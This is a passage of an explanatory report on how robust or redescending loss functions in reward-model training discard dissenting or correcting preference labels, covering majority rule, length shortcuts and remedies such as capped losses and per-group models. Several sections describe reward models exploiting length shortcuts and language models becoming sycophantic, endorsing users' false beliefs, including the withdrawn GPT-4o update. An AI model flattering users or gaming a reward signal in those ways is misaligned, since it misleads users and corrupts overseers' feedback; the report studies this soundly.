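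A two-to-one verdict is hard to predict whether the third annotator was careless or principled, so the lower accuracy on disputed posts doesn't show that anything went wrong. The difference in confidence is more informative, because training on majority verdicts made the model surer of its wrong answers at the boundary than training on vote shares did, without improving accuracy. A reward model trained with a symmetric loss has the same target as one trained on majority verdicts, so it may well become overconfident in the same way. Muhumuza and colleagues did not test reward models and present the connection as a hypothesis.

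They also admit that three annotators per post are too few to separate different thresholds from noise. Any two-to-one split could reflect one person misreading the post. The title's claim about minority values is therefore a plausible reading of the data, but the study can't confirm it.

### Acceptable replies that lose

Forcing raters to choose one reply can also count against others they find acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge replies separately as acceptable or not. Each of 107 prompts had three replies and three judges. On 79% of the prompts, at least two replies each had the approval of two or more judges, so a procedure that keeps only one reply would discard at least one that most judges accepted.

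That percentage is less impressive than it looks, because participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies. Also, 41% of prompts had no unique winner, so the choice of which reply to discard was arbitrary for those prompts.

The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the discarded replies had merit. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted a reply with pragmatic advice. A majority rule would keep only that reply, but two of the judges also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, explaining that it offered realistic options.

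Participants accepted more than one reply in 70% of their judgements. A label recording only that A is better than B would have hidden this, since it doesn't show whether the rater found B unacceptable or almost as good. Chua and colleagues warn that forced choices may themselves create the convergence that RLHF assumes. A loss that then fits a 100% preference for A makes the distortion worse, because it drives B's score far below A's even if nearly everyone would have been content with B.

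### Which raters would lose their labels

All of this research concerns aggregation, the step that turns many judgements into one target, and none of it involved training a model with a redescending loss. No published work seems to have measured which groups' preference labels such a loss rejects, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Measuring the share of each group's labels that a loss ignores can reveal a disparity that a simple count hides. Suppose 100 raters, 90 white and 10 Black, compare the chatbot's reply about the lynching tree with a refusal, and that 36% of white raters and 70% of Black raters prefer the refusal, in line with their safety ratings. The refusal gets about 39 votes and loses. If the model becomes certain of the majority's choice, the loss ignores 36% of the white raters' labels and 70% of the Black raters' labels, even though about four in five of the ignored labels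 come from white raters. In the more balanced DICES pool, where most raters called the reply unsafe, the same loss would have ignored the labels favoring the reply instead.

### Is majority rule legitimate?

One can accept all this and still think the majority should win. A single model has to give some reply to a prompt, and when raters split 70 to 30 on a pair, the majority's choice disappoints fewer of them. Majority rule also counts all raters equally, and none of them gains influence by exaggerating. At common settings, later training would almost always produce the majority's reply anyway.

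The premise that there must be one answer is weakest for matters of taste. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that a user can be in the minority on formality, detail and communication style at once. If users split 60 to 40 on each of these independently, a model that follows the majority on all three fully suits only 22% of them. For such preferences, the developer can let the model adapt to each user. The premise is stronger when a reply could harm other people, and Gârbacea would keep universal safety limits in those cases.

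Raters are hired contractors or volunteers, so a majority of them is also not a majority of the people affected. As the lynching example shows, the verdict can depend on whom the developer recruited. A preference dataset need not have the defined electorate, public question or protection for minorities that usually come with voting in a democracy.

Gârbacea adds that no way of combining preferences is neutral, and cites Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can meet several reasonable conditions at once. She concedes that the theorem concerns rankings and doesn't transfer directly to reward models. It also needs at least three alternatives, while a preference label compares two. But even with two replies, no way of combining preferences is neutral, as a small example shows. Six raters give reply A scores of 58 to 62, averaging 60, and reply B scores of 48 to 52, averaging 50. Four others find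 A offensive and give it 8 to 12, averaging 10, while giving B 58 to 62, averaging 60.

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 40 | 54 | B |
| Majority of choices | 6 votes | 4 votes | A |
| Biweight applied to the ratings | 60 | 54 | A |

Majority rule and the biweight both choose A, but only the six-to-four vote shows that many raters objected. The biweight gives A a score of 60, the same score it would have received if the four objectors had never rated it.

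With preference labels, rejecting some labels can even make a model go against the majority of raters. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, the model trained on the Brier score learned to predict the opposite of what 90% of raters wanted on harmful requests. Anyone who defends redescending losses because the majority should decide would have to object to that result.

A developer who picks a loss function also picks a rule for settling disagreements, usually without saying so. The choice appears in the code as a constant such as γ or η, which papers describe as a setting for noise. Fujisawa and colleagues are unusual in stating that their method takes the majority's opinion as its target.

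### Strong objections and mild preferences

The example also depends on how strongly people feel. The six raters prefer A by about 10 points and the four prefer B by about 50, but all ten preference labels count the same. A label doesn't show whether a rater thinks a reply is slightly wordy or thinks it degrades people like them.

Strong, opposing preferences are fairly common. MultiPref annotators marked whether the better reply was slightly or significantly better, and Zhang and colleagues derived similar grades from HelpSteer2's scores. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Choosing a single winner for such a pair overrides someone's strong preference, whichever reply wins.

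Kirk and colleagues chose a slider for PRISM partly to record how strongly people feel, since a developer can turn ratings into rankings but can't recover ratings from rankings. They acknowledge that sliders are more demanding to use, which adds noise, and that one person's 20 may mean the same as another's 40. A rule that gives strong feelings more weight also gives more influence to raters who exaggerate. In the example, the four could have given A a score of zero to lower its average further. The biweight blocks this tactic, but only by ignoring sincere objections along with insincere ones.

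The strength of an objection is at best a partial guide to whether it deserves protection. The strongest objections in a dataset may be about harm to the rater, or they may come from someone who wants other people to have fewer rights.

### A minority view that should lose

Suppose 10% of raters consistently prefer replies that describe an ethnic group as inferior. They understand the task, give the same answers a month later and stand by their reasons, so their labels express a value they really hold. A developer should still refuse to train the assistant to satisfy them, even in proportion to their number. Kirk and colleagues ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" human feedback, and note that some preferences are incompatible with other people's interests.

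A redescending loss would probably discard these labels, but for the wrong reason. If the same people made up 60% of the raters, the loss would keep their labels and discard the objections. The view is unacceptable because of its content, regardless of how many raters hold it or how confident the model is. The developer therefore needs an explicit rule against such replies that applies whatever most raters prefer.

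An explicit rule still involves a value judgement, and it will sometimes overrule the majority too. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority verdicts on the 350 DICES conversations with those of Google's own safety experts, and the two differed on 34%. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. These experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have noticed more harm than the crowd did, or only applied a stricter policy. But the people who write a policy can give their reasons, and those who disagree can argue with it, which they can't do when a label loses its weight during training.

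## What is lost when dissent corrects the reward model

When a label strongly contradicts a reward model, either the label or the model may be wrong. In the earlier calculation for raters who make mistakes 20% of the time, 83% of the contradicting labels were mistakes. Discarding all the contradicting labels removes those mistakes but also loses the 17% that were correct. The correct labels all belong to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and no other labels on those pairs could correct it.

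The damage is greatest when the model's errors have a common cause, such as a shortcut, which is a feature that is easy to detect and fits most labels but isn't what careful raters are judging. Examples include length, agreement with the user and a confident tone. Only pairs on which the shortcut favours the worse reply can expose it. The better the shortcut fits the remaining labels, the larger the residuals on those few pairs become.

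### Five labels against a shortcut

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs with one label each, and no rater makes a mistake. In 95 pairs, both replies are accurate and the rater picks the longer one. In the other five, the longer reply contains a false claim, and the rater notices and picks the shorter one. The example and its numbers are original to this report, not published results.

A reward model that measures only length has one parameter, the score gap between the longer and the shorter reply. Under the logistic loss, it learns a gap of 2.9 and predicts that raters choose the longer reply 95% of the time. The flip-noise likelihood with η = 5% can account for all five labels that favor the shorter reply as chance reversals, so the model's prediction approaches 100% and the gap keeps growing. Once the gap reaches 5, each of those five labels has about 11% of the influence it would have under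 the logistic loss, or 2% with η = 20%.

Now give the model a second parameter for truthfulness. The 95 ordinary pairs contain no information about it, because both replies are accurate, so only the five exceptions can teach it. Suppose also that truthfulness is harder to detect than length, so that the same pull changes the model's scores a hundred times more slowly. The last column shows how long plain gradient descent takes, starting from zero, to rank the true replies above the false ones:

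| Loss | Length only: predicted probability of the longer reply | Length and truthfulness: training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 95% | 1 (reference) |
| Flip-noise likelihood, η = 5% | 100% | about 1.7 times as much |
| Flip-noise likelihood, η = 20% | 100% | more than 1,000 times as much |
| Biweight, cutoff 0.9 | 100% | never gets there |

With η at 5%, the assumed share of errors equals the share of corrections, and the model learns about truthfulness late. With η at 20%, it hardly learns about truthfulness at all. The URM loss comes with a proof that overestimating η is harmless, but the proof treats each pair separately. In this example, the harm arises because the model applies what it learned from the other 95 pairs to the five corrections.

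### Confidence lowers weight, and lower weight raises confidence

As the 95 labels widen the gap, the five move to lower and lower margins. Under the logistic loss, the gap stops growing when each of the five pulls 19 times as hard as an agreeing label. Under the flip-noise likelihood, a contradicting label pulls at most (1 − η)/η times as hard as an agreeing one at the same gap. That limit is 19 when η is 5% and four when η is 20%. Five labels with four times the pull can't balance 95, so the gap keeps growing, which weakens the five further. The ratio of a contradicting label's pull to an agreeing one's is always one for the sigmoid loss and falls to zero for the biweight.

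Researchers in image recognition have used this feedback on purpose. The generalized cross-entropy loss, (1 − p^q)/q, multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by p^q, where q is a constant between 0 and 1. With two classes and q = 1, it is the sigmoid loss. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) notes that the loss was originally meant for noisy labels. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) used it to make a network rely on a shortcut as heavily as possible. They trained a second network alongside it and gave extra weight to the images the first got wrong.

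One of their datasets contains handwritten digits whose colour almost always reveals the digit. When colour and digit matched in 99.5% of the training images, an ordinary network recognised 35.3% of digits on a test set where colour was uninformative, and the second network recognised 63.4%. When they matched in 95% of the training images, the figures were 77.6% and 85.4%. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) also found that generalized cross-entropy worked better than the ordinary loss for training the deliberately biased network.

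The second network does the reverse of a redescending loss, and it succeeds because the images that contradict the shortcut have correct labels. On a dataset with many careless labels, the same method would probably concentrate on the errors. Nam and colleagues noted that their networks fitted the images that contradict the shortcut late in training, as earlier work had found for randomly labelled images. A persistently high loss therefore doesn't show whether an example corrects the model or is mislabelled.

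They also found that a shortcut does harm only when it is easier to learn than the intended feature. A network trained to recognise colour was almost unaffected when the digits also predicted the colour. The example with 100 pairs behaves similarly. If truthfulness were as easy to learn as length, the flip-noise likelihood with η = 20% would need only about five times as much training as the logistic loss. But checking whether a claim is true is surely harder than measuring a reply's length, so the case where length is easier to learn seems more realistic for language models.

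### Which labels a reward model contradicts most

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether real reward models rely on length as a shortcut. Of its three datasets, only WebGPT, a set of long answers to open questions, has human comparisons. WebGPT's labels favor the longer answer slightly, in 55.7% of comparisons. Yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, and the model agreed with only 61.5% of held-out labels. A language model trained with length as its only reward had a 56% win rate over the starting model, compared with 58% for one trained with the learned reward.

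They also tracked each training pair's margin. Most margins stayed near zero. Where the model strongly contradicted a label, it had overwhelmingly favoured the longer reply while the label favoured the shorter one. A redescending loss would reduce the weight of these labels most, yet the model's confidence came largely from length, which is a poor reason to overrule a rater. The labels may still be wrong, since a careless click for the shorter reply would contradict the model just as strongly.

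In another test, Singhal and colleagues retrained the reward model on roughly half of the data, keeping the pairs with low-confidence predictions. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 58.8% on WebGPT and from 70% to 59.5% on a set of technical answers ranked by upvotes. The dropped pairs evidently contained useful information, although they included labels that matched the confident predictions as well as labels that contradicted them.

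All of these models used the ordinary logistic loss, so giving full weight to labels that correct the model doesn't prevent shortcuts. But a redescending loss can make shortcuts worse. If raters choose the longer reply 60% of the time, a model that measures only length predicts a 60% chance that the longer reply is preferred under the logistic loss, and 100% under the URM loss at its recommended setting.

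### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false, is a more dangerous shortcut than length. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when a reward model learns it. They consider pairs of replies, one agreeing with the user's false belief and one correcting it, and convert the probability that raters prefer the agreeing reply into log odds. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the average log odds equals the average score of agreeing replies minus that of correcting ones. When this average is positive, even mild optimisation makes the language model more sycophantic.

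An average of log odds depends heavily on lopsided results. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing replies can win almost every comparison and still have the lower average score, provided that a few of them lose badly enough. To take an invented case, suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are harmless flattery and beat the correction 60% of the time, while one in ten repeats a dangerous falsehood and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average is

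0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09,

so the reward goes slightly against agreement.

A symmetric loss would remove this protection, even in a model that can score every reply separately, because the model would learn only the order of the replies. If training stops when every score gap is about 5, near-unanimous rejections of dangerous falsehoods count no more than mild preferences for flattery. The average gap is then 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4, so the reward strongly favours agreement.

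Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. For each of several thousand prompts, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with the models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30 to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from more candidates made sycophantic answers more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. The two sets of replies came from different instructions and may also differ in style, so agreement may not explain the whole gap in scores.

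Shapira and colleagues attribute sycophancy to the raters' preferences, not to a failure of reward modelling. A rater may prefer the more supportive answer or share the user's misconception. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that matching the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of human preference. On prompts where most raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user, the raters who reward a correction are the dissenters, and a loss that discards their labels increases the bias towards agreement.

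In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it three days later because it was excessively agreeable (FXStreet, 2025). According to OpenAI, offline evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. This is only an analogy, because no loss function discarded the testers' opinions and they had not identified sycophancy as the problem. But it shows that a few attentive people can notice a fault that most other evidence misses. Google's safety experts may have done the same when they overruled the crowd on some of the DICES conversations.

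### When the raters share the mistake

Raters also take shortcuts. If hurried raters choose the longer reply without reading it, their labels contribute to the length bias, and a loss that ignores those labels could reduce it. *Learning Where It Matters* provides a test of this. Its method, GAPO, shifts the model slightly in the direction that lowers a batch's average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall most. The weight depends on how fragile a margin is, not on whether the label contradicts the model.

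The experiment compared GAPO with DPO and the redescending Dr. DPO on Anthropic's data, with labels reversed either at random or in favour of shorter replies. The table gives accuracy on test pairs in percent:

| Reversed labels | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 20%, at random | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| 40%, at random | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 |
| 10%, by length | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
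| 20%, by length | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 40%, by length | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

When there were few biased labels, Dr. DPO beat DPO by ten points. With 20% or more biased labels, it did worse than both DPO and guessing. There were probably enough biased labels by then for the model to learn "shorter is better" first, so the correct labels that contradict this rule became the outliers. The exact crossover is uncertain because DPO did worse at 10% than at 20%, which suggests that results vary by several points between runs.

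GAPO held up better, but at 40% it only equalled DPO. It is also an imprecise filter. In a separate run with 20% of labels reversed at random, the fifth of labels it down-weighted most contained only 30.1% reversed labels, and the rest were correct.

Whether a redescending loss helps therefore depends on which labels the model fits first. It helps when errors are rare or scattered and the model can easily learn what careful raters are judging, but it does harm when most labels fit an easy shortcut and learning from the exceptions requires a harder feature. A developer can't determine which situation applies from the size of a residual or the number of large ones, and needs evidence from outside the fit, such as fact-checking the replies or having new raters relabel the data.

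Corrections differ from scattered errors in their combined effect. In the example with 100 pairs, the five corrections all push the truthfulness parameter the same way, and under the logistic loss these pushes add up. Five careless clicks on ordinary pairs would have no effect on that parameter. A redescending loss sets each label's weight from its own residual, so it can suppress the five corrections before their common pattern has changed the model.

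### Weights set by an outside test

Reweighting can reduce a reward model's reliance on a shortcut if the weights depend on something other than disagreement with the model. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) alter replies without changing their meaning, measure how far the margin moves, and give less weight to pairs whose margins are sensitive to these changes. A label that agrees with the model can therefore lose influence if the agreement depends on surface features.

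*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used a benchmark, RM-Bench, to set the weights. RM-Bench pairs correct replies with incorrect ones and varies their style. The correct reply is longer or more richly formatted in its Easy comparisons, and the incorrect reply is in its Hard ones. An ordinary reward model trained on 74,508 public preference pairs was right on 87.6% of Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

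The researchers estimated how extra weight on each training pair would change the model's losses on the benchmark, which they call the pair's susceptibility. They then chose weights that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points to 56.6% on Hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 points on Easy ones, while the overall score hardly changed. Because they used the same benchmark to set the target and measure the gain, the result looks somewhat better than it would on an independent test. On a second benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

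In a variant with separate targets for each type of task, a collection of pairs designed to counteract style bias gained weight on average. A redescending loss would reduce the weight of those pairs wherever the model was confident that the more elaborate reply should win.

The first set of weights also cut accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy comparisons for safety-related prompts that an assistant should answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the label favoured a full answer over a refusal no more than half as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. The longer reply in each pair was better because it answered the question. When the researchers restored the pairs to full weight and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard comparisons remained.

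## Ways to limit bad labels and keep dissent

A redescending loss judges a label only by how strongly the model contradicts it. A developer can also limit the damage from careless labels by reducing their influence less severely, or by using other information, such as who gave a label and how many raters agreed with it. The main designs differ in what they assume, what data they need and what they can still lose:

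| Design | Main assumption | Extra data needed | What it can still lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the pull of each label | Wrong labels are rare | None | Part of the minority's share |
| Score each rater | All raters share one true preference | Rater identities | Careful raters with unusual views |
| Train a model for each group | The chosen groups match real differences | Group membership | Dissent within a group |
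| Raise the weight of badly fitted labels | Poor fit is a sign of neglect | None, or group membership | Protection against wrong labels |
| Predict the spread of judgements | The spread reflects real opinions | Usually several judgements per item | The distinction between errors and opinions |
| Review rejected labels | Reviewers can recognise an error | New labels for a sample | Errors that the model agrees with |

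The worked examples for these designs are original calculations, not published results.

### Capping the pull of each label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduced a method called R3M. It adds a correction δ, which is zero or positive, to each label's margin and charges a penalty of λ per unit of correction. The loss for a label with margin z is

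−log σ(z + δ) + λδ.

Training chooses the corrections together with the reward model. The slope of the loss with respect to δ is σ(z + δ) − 1 + λ, so a positive correction grows until σ(z + δ) equals 1 − λ. The label's pull on the margin is 1 − σ(z + δ), which is then exactly λ. If the margin is high enough without help, the correction stays at zero and the label keeps its ordinary pull. Therefore

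pull = the smaller of 1 − σ(z) and λ.

This treats preference labels the way the Huber loss treats distant ratings. With λ = 0.5, a label at a margin of −3 has a pull of 0.5 instead of 0.953, and the pull is still 0.5 at a margin of −30. The loss is convex in the margin, so the result on a single pair doesn't depend on the starting point.

On a pair split 70 to 30 in favour of reply A, each label for B has a pull of 0.5 and each label for A has a pull of 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of A. They balance when

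0.7(1 − p) = 0.3 × 0.5,

which gives p = 79%. If the 30% are dissenters, the right prediction is 70%, and if they all made mistakes it is 100%. The cap gives an answer between the two, and a developer who knows λ can still work out the original split from it.

A low cap distorts the split much more. With λ = 0.1, every label below a margin of 2.2 has the same pull, including labels that match the model's prediction. The model then predicts 96% for the 70 to 30 pair, and 90% even for a 51 to 49 pair.

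A moderate cap would also protect corrections. In the earlier example, 95 labels favoured the longer reply and five favoured a shorter, accurate one. With λ = 0.5, a model that measures only length predicts 97% for the longer reply, and each of the five corrections keeps about half the pull it would have under logistic loss. Many wrong labels also keep their pull, so the cap resists heavy noise less well than a symmetric loss does.

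Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can recover the true rewards if few enough labels are wrong. But the proof sets the penalty at 1/n in a loss averaged over n labels, which corresponds to λ = 1 for each label. At that value the cap never applies and every correction is zero, so the theorem in effect covers the ordinary logistic loss, and evidence for the cap has to come from the experiments.

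They combined R3M with DPO, trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's data and on Reddit summaries without reversing any labels, and had Claude 3 judge the results. They also tested a filter that trains DPO once, keeps only the pairs with a large enough margin, and trains again. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training, in percent:

| Method | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
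| DPO | 59.9 | 57.7 |
| DPO with R3M | 64.1 | 62.1 |
| DPO after filtering | 55.1 | 62.6 |

Each figure comes from about 800 prompts, so it has a sampling error of about 1.7 points. The cap helped on both datasets, whereas deleting pairs helped on the summaries and apparently hurt results on the dialogues. The filter also removed close pairs that the model ranked correctly, so these results don't isolate the effect of capping contradicting labels versus rejecting them.

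R3M gave a positive correction to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Hölder-DPO estimated that 25% of the labels in the same dialogue data were wrong. R3M's figures depend on the choice of λ and Hölder-DPO's on the choice of γ, so none of them is a measured error rate.

### Scoring raters instead of labels

If the developer knows who gave each label, a rater's other labels provide more evidence about whether this one is a mistake. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each rater a reliability R, the probability that the rater's label matches a true preference shared by everyone. Training alternates between three steps:

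1. For each label, compute the probability w that it is correct: w = Rp / [Rp + (1 − R)(1 − p)], where p is the model's probability for the rater's choice.
2. Train the model on the recorded label with weight w and on the opposite label with weight 1 − w.
3. Move each rater's reliability towards the average w of that rater's labels.

The pull in the second step is w − p. Substituting the formula for w gives the pull of the flip-noise likelihood with a flip rate of 1 − R. RE-PO therefore uses the same likelihood as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, but with a separate flip rate for each rater, and its pull still redescends.

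How much influence a rater loses depends on their record. At a margin of −3, a label's pull is 0.44 if the rater's reliability is 95% and 0.06 if it is 70%. When the model is undecided, the pulls are 0.45 and 0.20, so a rater whose reliability falls because they disagree with the model on one topic also loses influence on all other topics. Below 50% reliability, the pull changes sign and the model learns the opposite of what the rater chose.

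Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, which has training data from 227 identified raters. They compared the trained models' replies with reference replies on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge and corrects for length. The win rate rose from 36.7% with DPO to 41.1% with RE-PO for Llama-3-8B, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. A different AI judge found similar gains.

These gains don't show that scoring raters separately helps. On another dataset without rater identities, Cao and colleagues used one reliability for all labels and still found gains of 3.3 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral. Isolating the effect of separate scores would take a run on MultiPref with one shared reliability, which their comparison doesn't include. The 7-point gain also depended on starting the reliability at 90%. Starting it at 55, 75 or 99% gave gains of 2.4 to 2.9 points.

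The same tests included Hölder-DPO, again without planted errors. It scored 1.6 points higher than DPO with Mistral and 1.5 points lower with Llama.

#### The raters in the tail

On MultiPref, most raters ended with a reliability close to 100%, but a tail scored much lower. This tail appeared with both language models and with four different starting values, so it probably reflects something real in the labels. Cao and colleagues call these raters noisy annotators and describe their labels as "systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences", a description that would fit a careful minority equally well.

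RE-PO can't distinguish careless raters from dissenting ones. When the model is certain about every pair, RE-PO's estimate of a rater's reliability is the share of pairs on which the rater agrees with the model. A careless rater who clicks wrongly on 30% of pairs and a careful one who applies a different standard on 30% both score 70%. Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO recovers each rater's true reliability, but only if the model already matches the true preferences, where "true" means shared by all raters.

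The RE-PO paper shows individual labels that look like errors, but they come from the dataset without rater identities. In one example, the prompt asks for a single number that classifies a text. The favoured reply gives the right number and then adds a long series of unrelated exercises, some with wrong answers, while the rejected reply gives the number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct. The paper gives no such examples for the low-scoring raters on MultiPref.

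MultiPref could help show whether low-scoring raters are careless or share a different standard, since four people labelled each pair. If the low-scoring raters often agree with one another against the rest, they probably share a standard, but if each dissents alone, carelessness is more likely. Researchers could also check whether the low-scoring raters are mostly experts or mostly crowdworkers, since Jha found that the two groups sometimes named opposite winners.

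There may also be no natural cutoff between good and bad raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined how inconsistent each rater was in PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, and found that inconsistency varied continuously, without separate clusters.

Screening raters by their written reasons is fairer, because a rater with a coherent reason for an unpopular choice can pass. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which raters were asked to give a written reason for 28% of choices. More than 350 raters were removed for failing several checks, for example by repeatedly giving poor reasons or copying and pasting them.

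### A separate model for each group

A model trained on one group's labels doesn't have to treat that group's shared views as errors. NUTMEG applies this idea to the labels, and other methods apply it to the reward model. *PAFO* (2026), for example, first trains a reward model on everyone's labels and then continues training it on the minority's labels alone, using the ordinary logistic loss.

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, also train a model for each group but give less weight to the group's most unusual labels. They start from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data and adapt it to raters from one country in PRISM. If the global model gives a label a margin z, the label's weight is

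e^(z/β) when z is negative, and 1 otherwise.

With β = 1, a label at a margin of −1 has a weight of 0.37, and one at −3 has 0.05. The weights stay fixed during training because they come from the global model, not the one being trained. An optional filter first removes the labels that match the global model's predictions.

Oh and colleagues interpret a label that strongly contradicts the global model in two ways. In the first, small disagreements reflect subtle but real cultural differences, while large ones go against a strong global consensus. In the second, a group's labels mix real preferences with errors, and a larger disagreement is more likely to be an error.

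The first interpretation describes where the label stands but gives no reason to discount it. The second gives a reason, but it depends on how often the group really disagrees with the consensus. Suppose 5% of labels are random clicks, and the group's real preference is the reverse of the global model's on one in ten of the pairs where that model is confident. Among the contradicting labels on those pairs, the share of real preferences is

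0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 79%.

If the group differs on only one pair in a hundred, the share is 28%. The weighting is therefore most accurate for groups that hardly differ from the majority, and these groups least need their own model.

The main experiment used an older reward model from the OpenAssistant project and raters from seven countries, leaving out the United States and Britain. The table gives average accuracy on test labels in percent:

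| Training labels from the country | All test labels | Test labels that contradict the global model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the global model itself) | 58.6 | 0 by definition |
| All, equal weight | 62.1 | 27.4 |
| All, weighted | 61.1 | 18.2 |
| Contradicting labels only, equal weight | 46.9 | 63.0 |
| Contradicting labels only, weighted | 62.7 | 40.6 |
| Filtered and weighted, with tuned settings | 63.4 | 28.7 |

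Weighting alone removed a third of what the country's model had learned about its distinctive preferences, and overall accuracy also fell slightly. Combining the weights with the filter gave the best overall accuracy, 1.3 points above ordinary training. With Tülu 3, a newer and larger reward model, weighting alone did best, but it beat ordinary training by only 0.15 points.

Oh and colleagues don't consider a higher score in the last column necessarily better, because the model may have become skewed towards extreme opinions. The very low overall accuracy after training on contradicting labels alone supports this concern. But the last column also includes the preferences that would make a country want its own model.

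One of their examples of highly divergent content is a reply about slicing a cheesecake that ends in stray computer code, which is plainly defective. In another, the assistant calls the National party "a party for white middle aged men and women", which they class as an unwarranted opinion. But the user had asked what the assistant disliked about the party, so a rater could reasonably have wanted an opinion.

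New Zealand had its best result with β = 4, the softest weighting tested. The paper suggests that stronger weighting may have removed useful information for that country.

#### What the weighting can remove

Suppose 90% of a group's raters prefer reply A on some question, but the global model favours B by a margin of 3. Each label for A then has a weight of 0.05, while each label for B has full weight. The group's own model learns to predict A with probability

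0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) = 31%,

so it predicts the opposite of what nearly everyone in the group wants. With β = 4 the prediction would be 81%. Adding the filter removes the labels for B, because the global model agrees with them. Only labels for A remain, and with enough training the prediction goes to 100%, which erases the 10% within the group who prefer B.

Oh and colleagues warn that national averages may hide minorities within countries. They intend the weighting as a safeguard against harmful content, but disagreement with a global model is a poor measure of harm. An explicit content rule would provide that safeguard without discounting the group's other unusual views.

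### Raising the weight of badly fitted labels

Group-robust training does the reverse of a redescending loss by giving the most weight to the groups the model fits worst. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes one such method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, which gives the language model a group label and minimises the largest loss of any group. If the model fits a minority worst, training shifts towards that minority's labels until another group has a higher average loss.

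But a group can have a high loss even when the model fits it perfectly. The logistic loss can't fall below 0.61 on a group whose raters split 70 to 30 on every pair, but it can fall to 0.20 on a group that splits 95 to 5. Minimising the largest loss therefore favours the first group, whether its raters disagree sincerely or click carelessly.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing among finished models, using votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two groups drawn at random in proportion to their size preferred opposite models 42 to 47% of the time, mostly because English and non-English prompts had different winners. The method spreads use over several models instead of picking one for everybody, with probabilities chosen to help the worst-served groups. On held-out votes,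 this raised the worst group's win rate, while the best-served groups did modestly worse.

#### Worst-case training without groups

Developers who don't know the groups can use distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains for the worst dataset within some distance of the real one. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed a version of DPO called KLDPO that weights each label in proportion to

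e^(loss/τ), which equals p^(−1/τ).

With τ = 0.1, KLDPO gives a label 20 times the weight of one whose loss is 0.3 lower. Dr. DPO works in the opposite direction, multiplying a label's gradient by p^(1/β′), where p is the probability the model gives that label, so the factor shrinks as the loss rises. Both papers describe their methods as distributionally robust, but KLDPO assumes that users will resemble the labels the model fits badly, while Dr. DPO assumes that those labels are wrong.

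KLDPO did well when preferences changed between training and testing. In one test, the researchers trained small models on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated them on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. DPO's performance fell as the preferences shifted, while KLDPO's stayed stable. In another test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences from a reward model. KLDPO raised accuracy at following instructions from 62% to as much as 75%, but lowered accuracy on one set of multi-step reasoning problems from 44% to 36% or less. The preferences in both tests came from automatic scores, so there were no careless raters whose mistakes KLDPO could have amplified.

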